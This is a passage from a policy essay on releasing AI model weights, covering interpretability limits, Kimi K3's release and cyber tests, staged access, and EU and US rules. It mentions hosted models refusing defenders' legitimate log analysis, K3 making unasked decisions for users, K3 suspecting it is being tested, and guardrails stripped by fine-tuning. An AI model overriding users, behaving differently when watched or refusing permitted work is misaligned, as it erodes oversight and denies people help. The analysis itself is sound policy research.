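But the same internal direction can have a new effect after fine-tuning. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that caused backtracking when strengthened in the R1-distilled version, but not in the original. Someone who had studied only the original would have had no reason to link the direction to that behaviour. This is a problem for safety claims about published weights, which have to cover the models that others can make by further training.

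Findings are harder to carry over to larger models, though some broad patterns hold. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), a study of the labels that AI models write for features, reports a similar structure in three sizes of Gemma 3 and in a Llama model. But the effects in *Do I Know This Entity?* were weaker in Gemma 2 9B than in the 2-billion-parameter model, and other abilities appear only in larger models.

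Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen 3 models plan ahead by having them complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", a model must already represent the word "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest models always chose "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters fell in between. They often failed, but they had features for the planned word and did much better when the researchers made those features five times stronger.

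A developer that tested only the behaviour of the smallest models would have concluded that Qwen does not plan. Looking inside the middle-sized models would have given some warning. Interpretability is useful here because it can reveal an ability before the model uses it reliably. But the Qwen models seldom planned far ahead on rhymes, so Anthropic's finding about Claude did not hold for them.

The worked example can put a value on this. With a 5% chance of a serious flaw, a perfect test was worth 70 before publication. Suppose that the developer instead learns whether an earlier, published model had the flaw. With probability t, the new model matches the old one in this respect. Otherwise the old result is uninformative and the new model has the usual 5% chance. The developer publishes only if the old model was sound, which happens 95% of the time, and expects

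0.95 × [100 − 1,500 × 0.05(1 − t)] = 23.75 + 71.25t.

Without the information it would expect 25, so the information is worth 71.25t − 1.25 when t is above about 2%. That is 70 if findings always carry over, 34 if they carry over half the time, and 13 if they carry over a fifth of the time. For the model already published, the same discovery comes too late to affect the decision.

### Greenblatt's weighing

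Even if open weights help safety research, the harm from publishing them may outweigh that benefit. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. In his essay, written soon afterward, Greenblatt asks what would happen if a developer published the weights of a model that could do this.

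He estimates about 100,000 expected deaths a year, mostly from a small chance of a terrible pandemic. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and he thinks open weights at this level would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths, so the rest must come from a larger increase or from worse pandemics. He calls the estimate quite uncertain. He puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing weights instead of hosting the model are as large.

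Safety research and public awareness therefore have to make up the difference. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people. Of eight billion people, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. Open weights would offset 100,000 deaths a year if each year they reduced this risk by one part in 16,000, and he thinks they probably reduce it by more.

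The weakness of this argument is that an equally small effect in the other direction would double the harm. Greenblatt accepts that open weights may also increase the larger risks, for example by helping outside researchers make AI more capable. A commenter adds that a state such as North Korea could fine-tune a model it could not have built. Nobody can measure an effect of one part in 16,000, so the conclusion depends on judgement about which effect is larger and on how likely takeover is. For somebody who thinks takeover is a thousand times less likely, open weights would have to reduce the risk by one part in 16 to offset the harm.

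Greenblatt doesn't recommend such releases, which he says would mean "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. But he thinks people who worry mainly about AI takeover should not campaign against them. He wants developers to test these models properly and to filter virology from the training data, which he guesses might cut the risk by a factor of two or three.

But he expects open weights to be harmful once a model can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy itself and survive without human help. Publication would then add directly to the danger that the safety research is supposed to reduce. His argument supports the circularity objection to some extent for less capable models, but much less once developers offer good access or models pass those thresholds.

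### How far the evidence is from a guarantee

To settle the question before publication, interpretability would have to rule out dangerous behaviour. Hanna and Ameisen called their study the largest of its kind on open models, and the largest model whose circuits they analysed had 14 billion parameters. R1 is about 48 times as large. Their method produces a graph of how features influence each other and the next word for a single prompt. To calculate these effects exactly, it has to treat attention, meaning which earlier words the model draws on, as fixed. A guarantee would have to cover prompts nobody has tried, and how the model decides where to attend on them.

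The graphs also depend on the sparse autoencoders used to build them. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), researchers trained sparse autoencoders twice from different random starting points and compared the resulting graphs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole graphs scored 0.22 when features were paired one to one and 0.57 when combinations of features were allowed. The score was 0.47 when the graphs included only the features selected as important, and much of the loss came from features just below the cutoff. Two examiners using the same method on the same model could therefore give a regulator noticeably different explanations.

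Even a good tool leaves some of the model's activity unexplained, and outsiders can increase the unexplained part by changing the model. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's official autoencoders to Gemma models before and after pruning (deleting some of the weights, often to make a model cheaper to run).

| Model | Unexplained before pruning | Unexplained after deleting half the weights |
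|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.1% | 2.4% or 7.7%, depending on the method |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.7% | 53.3% with the cruder method |

The percentages are shares of the variation in the model's internal activity, not measures of danger, and most of the unexplained variation may be harmless. But a developer that has searched only the explained part cannot rule out a dangerous mechanism in the rest, which is more than half of the variation in the pruned Gemma 2 model.

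## An open model near the frontier: Kimi K3, July 2026

Eighteen months after DeepSeek published R1, another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights of Kimi K3. The newsletter Interconnects judged it the closest an open model had come to the frontier since R1. K3 complicates any rule that sets strict requirements for publishing weights. If people can already download a comparable model, the rule may hold back only the developer that obeys it. The strength of this objection depends on how good the available models are and who can use them.

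### Eleven days from hosting to publication

Moonshot AI opened K3 to users through its apps and API on 16 July 2026. Its announcement that day, *Kimi K3* (2026), promised the weights by 27 July. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that the company put them on Hugging Face on that date, with a technical report. Moonshot thus released the weights eleven days after announcing the model, whereas OpenAI, by Commey's count, took 264 days to release the largest GPT-2 weights. Moonshot had also set its deadline before it could learn anything from hosting the model.

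K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI, in one closely connected system. Few people own such a system, but many could rent one. At $2 an hour per chip, the price assumed earlier for gpt-oss, 64 chips would cost about $3,100 a day. That is too much for a casual user but not for a criminal group. People can also pay a company to host the model, and that company then decides which filters to apply, if any.

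In its announcement, Moonshot compares K3 with leading models on 35 benchmark results and says that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but generally beats the other models tested. On Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, K3 scored 88.3, Fable 5 84.6 and Sol 88.8. On a set of very hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5 and Fable 5 53.3. Moonshot ran many of these tests itself, often with its own software around K3, and some of Fable 5's scores may include answers from its weaker fallback, Opus 4.8. But *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also puts K3 very near the frontier, second only to Fable 5 on one independent test of office work.

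The announcement includes no safety tests. In it, Moonshot warns of "excessive proactiveness": K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when it meets a small problem or an unclear instruction. Moonshot advises developers to set firmer limits in the system prompt, but anyone who runs the weights can leave those limits out. NVIDIA, which also offers the model, lists how Moonshot collected the training data as undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell from that listing whether Moonshot filtered out dangerous knowledge.

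### Tests by outsiders

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI in the United States, jointly tested K3's hacking ability. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out.

ExploitBench has 41 tasks in which a model must turn a flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous strongest open model at hacking, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. The leading models achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target machine, on an average of 20 tasks, while K3 never achieved it.

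The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading US models step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times. The simulated network had a built-in route for attackers and no defenders, so K3's one success doesn't mean it could break into a well-run company. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems without help once somebody had given it a way in.

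K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the US models' filters to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers would face those filters. An attacker who cannot get past them might find K3 more useful than a stronger hosted model.

The results are preliminary. The testers could run only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They also don't describe training K3 to be harmful before testing it, which OpenAI had done with gpt-oss, so somebody with the weights may be able to make it more dangerous than the tests showed.

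Later work gives a reason to be cautious about behavioural tests of K3. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that tests safety in settings from chat to robot control, checked whether models' written reasoning showed that they suspected a test. K3's did in 85 of 660 hazardous episodes (13%) and in 7% of harmless ones. Including hedged suspicions raised the 13% to 16%. K3's public weights make it easier for outsiders to look for an internal direction that corresponds to this suspicion and subtract it, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the result could no longer affect the decision to publish.

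### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag by finding a closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two releases. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. That gives a lag of four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives figures for both general ability and hacking.

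| Measured by | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Every estimate of the lag is below a year, but the figures do not show a steady trend. AISI's estimate shrank, Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew slightly, and Epoch's latest figure for hacking is at the top of AISI's range. The two groups use different tests, and a single strong release can move the result.

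AISI cautions that its figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. K3 had not made that jump three months later. But by late October, Epoch AI reported that another open model, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. The task differs from ExploitBench, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that K3's failures in July are a poor guide to what open models can do a few months later.

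AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. If the pattern holds, a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its closed model can expect someone to publish the weights of a similar model within months. Withholding its own weights may delay the harm by about that long.

### What a substitute changes

A release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds, depends on the available substitutes, as Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that Commey recounts. Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the harm. GLM-5.2 might do as well as K3 at finding a flaw in a program but much worse at carrying out a long attack on a network.

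If a rule required an American developer to test a model no better than K3 for a year before publishing its weights, attackers could use K3 during that year. The rule would prevent little harm, and people who would have preferred the American model would go without it. Commey points out that US chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

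This argument doesn't help the developer of the strongest open model. When Moonshot published K3, no open model that AISI and CAISI had tested matched it at hacking. Closed models were better, but their developers could monitor and block users. Moonshot could claim that K3 added only modestly to what GLM-5.2 could already do, but such additions accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues warned. In the simulated attack, the baseline has already moved from step 11 to step 17.

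The worked example can include substitutes. A flawed published model brings a benefit of 100 and damage of 1,500. Suppose attackers would do 60% of that damage anyway with other models. Publishing then adds only 600 of damage, a flawed model is worth −500, and the expected value is

100(1 − *p*) − 500*p* = 100 − 600*p*.

The tolerable flaw probability rises from 6.7% to 16.7%. But honest users can turn to other models too. If 60% of the benefit would also occur anyway, publishing adds a benefit of only 40, the expected value becomes 40 − 600*p*, and the tolerable probability returns to 6.7%. With *a* for the share of harm and *b* for the share of benefit that would occur anyway, the formula is

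*p* = 100(1 − *b*) / [1,500(1 − *a*)].

| Harm that would occur anyway | Benefit that would occur anyway | Tolerable flaw probability | Worth of knowing beforehand, at *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 6.7% | 70 |
| 60% | 0% | 16.7% | 25 |
| 60% | 60% | 6.7% | 28 |
| 20% | 60% | 3.3% | 38 |

Timing alone can make the shares equal. If a period is a month and another developer publishes an equally good model with the same flaw after four months, publishing now affects only four of the ten periods, so it adds 40% of the harm and 40% of the benefit. The developer should be as sure as before that its model is sound, but a perfect test is worth 28 instead of 70. A coming substitute is therefore a reason to spend less on evidence, but it doesn't by itself justify accepting a higher chance of a flaw.

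The last row describes a case in which honest users have good alternatives and attackers do not. Most people who wanted help with office work in July 2026 could already use Fable 5 or Sol, which were better than K3 overall. People who wanted help with a break-in would have run into those models' filters. If many users are in this position, strong hosted models weaken the case for publishing weights. Published weights still offer benefits that hosted models cannot, such as privacy, freedom to modify the model and protection from sudden withdrawal. Nobody has measured what share of K3's honest users or attackers had good alternatives.

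### Who withholding delays

In the arithmetic above, the share of harm that would occur anyway is fixed. Commey instead lets it grow with time and vary among three groups: sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and defenders. With the baseline figures, a defender has a 50% chance of having found a substitute for a withheld model after a year, compared with 61% for a sophisticated attacker.

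Publishing the weights immediately would raise both chances to 100%, adding 39 percentage points for the attacker and 50 for the defender. If the model is equally useful to both, the defender gains more. Opportunistic attackers usually have almost no other way to get such a model, so publication gives them nearly the full capability. Withholding a model therefore delays opportunistic attackers the most and sophisticated attackers the least, with defenders in between. This order depends on how quickly each group finds substitutes. In a different example, where defenders find them much faster than attackers, Commey finds that publication adds 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers as to the defenders.

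The model then compares four policies:

- **Controlled access.** The developer hosts the model or lets only approved users have it.
- **A window for defenders.** Selected defenders get the model first, and the developer publishes the weights later.
- **Open weights with guardrails.** The developer publishes immediately with default guardrails, which skilled users can remove.
- **Open weights with minimal restrictions.**

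Commey scores each policy by adding up its benefits over time, subtracting the harm, and giving later years less weight. In the baseline, the one-time penalty for copies that nobody can recall is 0.38 for weights with guardrails, 0.52 for weights with minimal restrictions, and zero for controlled access. Commey also tests other values, and notes that controlled access can cause lasting losses too, for example if someone breaks into the provider or a government takes control of it.

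In a simplified version, Commey derives the condition under which publishing overtakes control. Imagine that sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute, and that controlled access is then better than publishing by a certain amount. Let θ be that amount as a share of all the harm these attackers would do if they had the model from the start. Publishing becomes the better policy when attackers find substitutes at a yearly rate above

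λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ),

where ρ is the rate at which the model discounts the future, 0.35 a year in the baseline. If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so publishing is better if attackers need less than about 2.9 years on average. If θ is 0.8, they must need less than about nine months. A larger loss from unrecallable copies raises θ and makes the condition harder to meet. At θ of 1 or more, no rate is fast enough. If θ is zero or less, publishing is at least as good however slowly attackers find substitutes.

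The measured lag of four to seven months should not be used in this condition just because it is shorter than nine months. Commey warns that the gap between release dates is not the time an attacker needs to obtain and use a substitute. The lag also exists only because developers keep publishing strong models. A developer that uses it to justify publishing is assuming that the others will publish regardless of its own decision.

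With the baseline inputs, the window for defenders scores best at −1.067, followed by open weights with guardrails at −1.112, controlled access at −1.459 and minimally restricted weights at −1.955. Doubling the 0.38 loss would put controlled access ahead of open weights with guardrails. Commey also ran the model on 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Open weights with guardrails came first in 43.6% of the combinations, the window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

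These percentages are shares of the combinations of assumptions, not the chance that a policy is right. Controlled access came first in 32.3% of combinations when Commey allowed a wider range of values, and in only 7.7% with a narrower range. Because the inputs are illustrative, the model is most useful for identifying which facts would settle a disagreement, such as how long hospitals take to deploy a new defence.

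For instance, a window helps only if defenders finish deploying their protection before it closes and before attackers get a substitute. For a window of *t* years, the chance of this is

*d* / (*d* + λ) × (1 − e^(−(*d* + λ)*t*)),

where *d* is the yearly rate at which defenders finish and λ the rate at which attackers find substitutes. The baseline assumes that defenders take about five months on average. With those figures the eleven days between K3's hosted launch and its weights give a 7% chance, compared with 72% for the best window in the baseline, which lasts 1.72 years. K3's eleven days were not really a window for defenders anyway, because Moonshot opened the hosted model to everyone.

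### When hosted models refuse a defender

Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 break-in is the best-known case of a defender needing an open model. Its staff first sent the attack logs to leading hosted models, which refused to analyse them because they contained real attack commands. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names Claude Opus and Fable among those models, though Commey notes that Hugging Face did not name the providers. The staff then finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also avoided sending more attack data to outside providers.

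The filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they delayed an emergency response. GLM-5.2 helped because it didn't refuse, and an attacker could use it for the same reason. CAISI found that its safeguards allowed it to help build software attacks.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a disagreement about the consequences. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot adapt that fast. Likewise, in Commey's model, publishing an AI system helps defenders only if they can put it to use quickly enough.

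One incident is also not enough to show that defenders need public weights. Commey suggests that a provider could set up an emergency mode for identified responders, with logging and a later review, or that a critical organisation could keep a vetted, unpublished model on its own machines. Both arrangements would have to be in place before an attack, and small organisations might not qualify. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a self-hosted model ready for work those safeguards block.

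### The industry letter and its critics

In July 2026 a group of companies signed an open letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. CBS News counts more than 70 signatories, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The letter acknowledges "real and distinct risks" but argues that open models make advanced AI more accessible, let more people find and repair vulnerabilities, and give defenders abilities comparable to those of attackers. Several signatories would profit from wider use of open models, including NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft, which rents out computers.

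Anthropic, which sells hosted access, did not sign. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, saying the opposite was "at least as likely". Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, reports that Anthropic said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities. Alexander found this ambiguous, because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that forecast is right, Anthropic's condition would soon exclude the strongest open models.

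*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) made the case for publishing even frontier models a year before K3. Brooks argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only on confident evidence of unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Otherwise, he argues, everyone will have to rent essential technology from a few companies that users cannot inspect. He accepts that an open model may be impossible to withdraw if its dangers are discovered after release.

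That concession weakens his demand for confident evidence, because hosting a model first would provide some of that evidence while the developer can still withdraw the model. Brooks could reply that waiting has downsides too, and that restrictions tend to stay once governments impose them. If necessary, he would accept outside tests before release and a written account of why the developer decided to publish. A developer could meet both requirements without explaining the model's internals.

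Alexander also opposes an immediate ban, for a different reason. He expects open weights to prove unsustainable eventually, but thinks campaigning against them now would use up political influence and fail. He argues that harm from criminals will probably grow in steps, so that AI will help somebody kill two people with anthrax before it helps anybody kill thousands, and the government will act quickly after the smaller attack. He makes an exception for a superintelligent AI that tries to take control, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready.

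The weakness of this plan is that a ban on new open models cannot recall weights already released, so attackers who used an open model in the first serious attack would still have it. Alexander partly allows for this, since he expects the closed frontier to stay about six months ahead, which would give defenders better models than the attackers have. But the Hugging Face staff had such models available and could not use them because of the filters.

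## Proposals and rules that grade requirements by release step

Governments or developers can decide on a release one step at a time and ask for more evidence before each step. This gives governments an alternative to banning open weights or permitting them by default. OpenAI tried this approach with GPT-2 in 2019, and others have since tried to turn it into a rule.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

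OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but at first published only the smallest of its four versions. It published the next two in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November.

Every stage put weights online, so OpenAI could not have reversed any of them. It kept control only of the versions it had not yet published, and it used its experience with the smaller versions to make decisions about the larger ones.

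In November OpenAI reported a survey in which researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The second-smallest version scored 6.07, the next 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest version. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write propaganda for several ideologies. OpenAI had also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest version's text, but thought it too unreliable to use alone. The company had found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the published versions.

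That last finding is weak, because OpenAI couldn't see what people did with a model on their own computers. The delay also lost some of its value in August, when two graduate students at Brown University published a replica of the largest version that they had trained from scratch.

Releasing models from smallest to largest works only if a small model is a good guide to a larger one. Credibility rose smoothly with size, so the smaller models were a good guide to it. But among the Qwen models that Hanna and Ameisen studied, the smallest showed no sign of the planning that the larger ones could do.

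### Tiers for access to weights

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. In *Beyond the Binary*, which they wrote in July 2025 and reissued in February 2026, they propose that a model should become more open as its developer demonstrates more safety. They don't number their tiers, but they describe four kinds of access:

- Most models could have open weights. Many of those already public would probably count as low-risk, so developers would not have to withdraw them.
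- If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science, only credentialed researchers could download it. UK Biobank, which holds health data on volunteers, controls access in a similar way.
- Other researchers could use a sandbox, in which they work with the model without getting the weights.
- If a developer can't release a model safely, it should not release it at all.

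They want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. In 2025 each developer was setting its own. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4 on its servers and warned that the model might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published an update to R1 that scored higher on a general index of ability. The index did not measure the danger Anthropic warned about, so the score doesn't show that R1 was equally dangerous, but nobody had a common test that could settle the question.

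The tier for credentialed downloads is the hardest to defend. It resembles Meta's arrangement for LLaMA, which lasted a week before the weights leaked, so a developer should want nearly as much evidence for this tier as for open weights. A sandbox is much safer because the developer can still close it. Whether outsiders hold the files matters more than how many users are approved.

Interpretability appears in the proposal only as something for research funders to support, alongside documentation and benchmarks. None of the tiers requires it.

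### Thinking Machines and Inkling

Mira Murati, who runs Thinking Machines Lab, was at OpenAI when it held back the full GPT-2 (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). Her company published the weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, and explained its release policy two weeks later in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company intends to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, and to use what it learns from each release to decide the next.

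The evidence covers what harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people can use it, and what happens without its guardrails. It also covers how prepared everyone else is, such as whether organisations can repair their software in time and catch attacks in progress. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year might therefore be safe enough next year without any change to it.

The company lists monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders as stages between keeping a model private and publishing it. It acknowledges that defenders learn by using capable models, but that each widening of access also lets in more people who might misuse them. The stages must also move fast enough that what defenders learn is still relevant. The policy is sensible, but the company sets no threshold for when defences are good enough, and it judges this for its own products.

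For Inkling, Thinking Machines gathered three kinds of evidence:

- **Internal tests.** One set covered weapons and hacking, both what the model knew and whether it could put that knowledge to use. Another covered ordinary misuse, including by agents with tools. A third paired harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio.
- **Outside testers.** Scale AI looked for general misuse. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for example about suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.
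- **A worst-case study.** The company fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous others could make it, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

In its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It says the outside testers also found no meaningful added risk. The card describes tests on versions of the model with their refusals suppressed.

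This is good evidence to ask for, and few developers of open models have reported anything like it. But the card gives only the conclusions of the weapons and hacking tests, though it does give scores for refusals. On adversarial requests, Inkling scored 78.0%, the highest of the six open models compared, while Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0%. As with gpt-oss, those scores are weak evidence of what an attacker could do. For the remaining weaknesses, the card recommends adding outside filters, which an attacker would leave out.

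The conclusion also concerns only marginal risk. Thinking Machines says it is not enough for a model to avoid advancing the most dangerous abilities, and that it also considered whether Inkling made harmful abilities easier to use. That question matters more for Inkling-Small, whose weights came out on 30 July, 15 days after its preview. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists 276 billion parameters for it, compared with Inkling's 975 billion. Yet Inkling-Small did slightly better on several tests, including command-line work (64.7% against 63.8%) and very hard academic questions (31.6% against 29.7%). Its compressed version runs on one Nvidia B300 chip, while Inkling's needs four.

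In 2019 OpenAI could treat its smallest model as the safest to publish first. Inkling-Small, however, was about as capable as the larger model and accessible to more people, so staging the two by size would have put the riskier model first.

### What a hosted stage is worth

The worked example can put a value on hosting a model before publishing it. Suppose a developer hosts the model for one period. If the model is flawed, there is a chance *d* that the flaw comes to light, and the developer then withdraws the model at a loss of 140. Otherwise it publishes the flawed model and the loss is 1,400. The expected value is

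100(1 − *p*) − [140*d* + 1,400(1 − *d*)]*p*,

so the tolerable flaw probability is

*p* = 100 / (1,500 − 1,260*d*).

To see how the length of the stage matters, suppose such flaws take three months on average to be found, with a constant chance of discovery each day.

| Length of the hosted stage | Chance of finding the flaw | Tolerable flaw probability | Expected value at *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
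| None | 0% | 6.7% | 25 |
| 11 days, as with Kimi K3 | 11% | 7.3% | 32 |
| 90 days | 63% | 14.2% | 65 |
| 264 days, the length of GPT-2's release | 95% | 33.0% | 85 |

The three-month figure is invented, and the table counts only one period of damage while the model is hosted, which makes longer stages look better than they are. Even so, a stage much shorter than the time a flaw takes to surface has little value, and it has even less if the developer has promised a publication date, because the promise makes it harder to act on bad news.

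### Should the release step matter at all?

Some people think requirements should depend on what a model can do and not on how its developer releases it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers, which regulators or an independent body would administer:

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
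| 2 | Research and development | Registered users, with tighter controls as ability rises | Open or restricted |
| 3 | Frontier work | Vetted organisations, with full records | Not public |

A regulator would assess each system's ability, autonomy, field of use, and declared purpose and safety record, then apply the highest tier that any of these indicates. Autonomy has five levels, from a system that only answers prompts to one that can acquire resources or modify its own deployment. A moderately able model could therefore move up a tier if it works for long periods without supervision, and a developer couldn't lower a powerful model's tier by calling it educational.

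The Hugging Face break-in supports this approach. OpenAI had not released the research model that did most of the damage, so that model would have faced the weakest requirements under a rule based only on release steps. A rule based on ability and autonomy would have applied from the start.

But the form of release still affects how much harm a given ability can do, as the worked example showed. Toh and Jain account for this by asking whether a model's safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning, which they call the test that matters for any open-weight release. They would also keep top-tier weights private, because publication ends every means of control. Their tiers can't, however, restrict the release of a model such as Kimi K3, which is close to the frontier and already public.

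The EU's AI Act bases its requirements on both training compute and how a model is released. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate and reduce that risk, whether it hosts the model or publishes the weights. Below that level, open-source developers are exempt from some documentation requirements.

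The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act does take account of the release step. Signatories agree to choose safeguards that suit how they will distribute the model. The listed examples include staged access, such as keeping the weights private at first. The code also lifts its security requirements for a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, which reflects part of the argument from substitutes.

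### What a withdrawal order can reach

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission may hold talks with the provider first, and can fine a provider that refuses the request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines a recall as any measure that aims to get a system back, take it out of service or disable it, and a withdrawal as any measure that aims to stop its further supply. These definitions cover AI systems, but Article 93 uses the same words for models. If they mean the same thing there, a provider could comply by making a serious attempt, and the Commission couldn't order it to succeed. For published weights, the provider could delete its own copies from public sites, ask others to delete theirs and warn users, much as Meta did after LLaMA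 leaked.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) names an EU representative whom the Commission can contact about Inkling. It also gives 15 July 2026 as the date the model entered the EU market. The weights came out the same day, so the limit applied immediately and the company could not have recalled the model.

Article 93 also doesn't cover most people who modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally become providers only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's guardrails in ten minutes takes far less than that, although anyone who then uses the model to commit a crime is still liable for it.

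Governments would have more success with the companies that host open models. Hadley (2026), writing about terrorists' use of AI, notes that people can run an open-weight model on their own machines or through a hosting company. Few users of Kimi K3 own 64 suitable chips, so an order to hosting companies could cut off many of them. It would have much less effect on the use of Inkling-Small, which can run on a single chip, and none on hosts in countries that ignore the order. Such an order would also affect fewer users as hardware improves and developers distil large models into smaller ones.

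California's SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a very expensive model, to build in the ability to shut it down fully and promptly. After open-model developers objected, the bill's sponsor limited this duty to training and to copies and derivatives that the developer controls. Without that limit, a developer who published such a model's weights would have broken the law as soon as somebody else downloaded them.

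With the limit, the shutdown duty would not have affected published copies, but it would still have been useful during internal use, because a company that must be able to shut down every copy has to keep a list of them. OpenAI needed ten days to find and stop every version of its research model in July 2026. A separate provision would have banned the release, including as open weights, of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how risky their use was. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but contains no shutdown duty.

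The United States has also used export controls. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open one. The department dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it. The order against Fable 5 a year later worked because Anthropic still held the weights. Export controls can keep weights from moving abroad only if they are applied before publication.

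### Does any rule require understanding of internals?

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not make an explanation of a model's internals a condition of release, nor did SB 1047 or the 2025 export rule. The AI Act does require that people who use a high-risk system, for instance to screen job applicants, be able to interpret its output. A company can meet that requirement by providing usable instructions and results, without knowing how the network computes those results.

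The Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model for an evaluation, including access to source code, so its experts could examine how the model works internally. The code of practice mentions making a model's written reasoning more transparent as one possible safeguard. Neither provision requires anyone to explain how a model works before releasing it.

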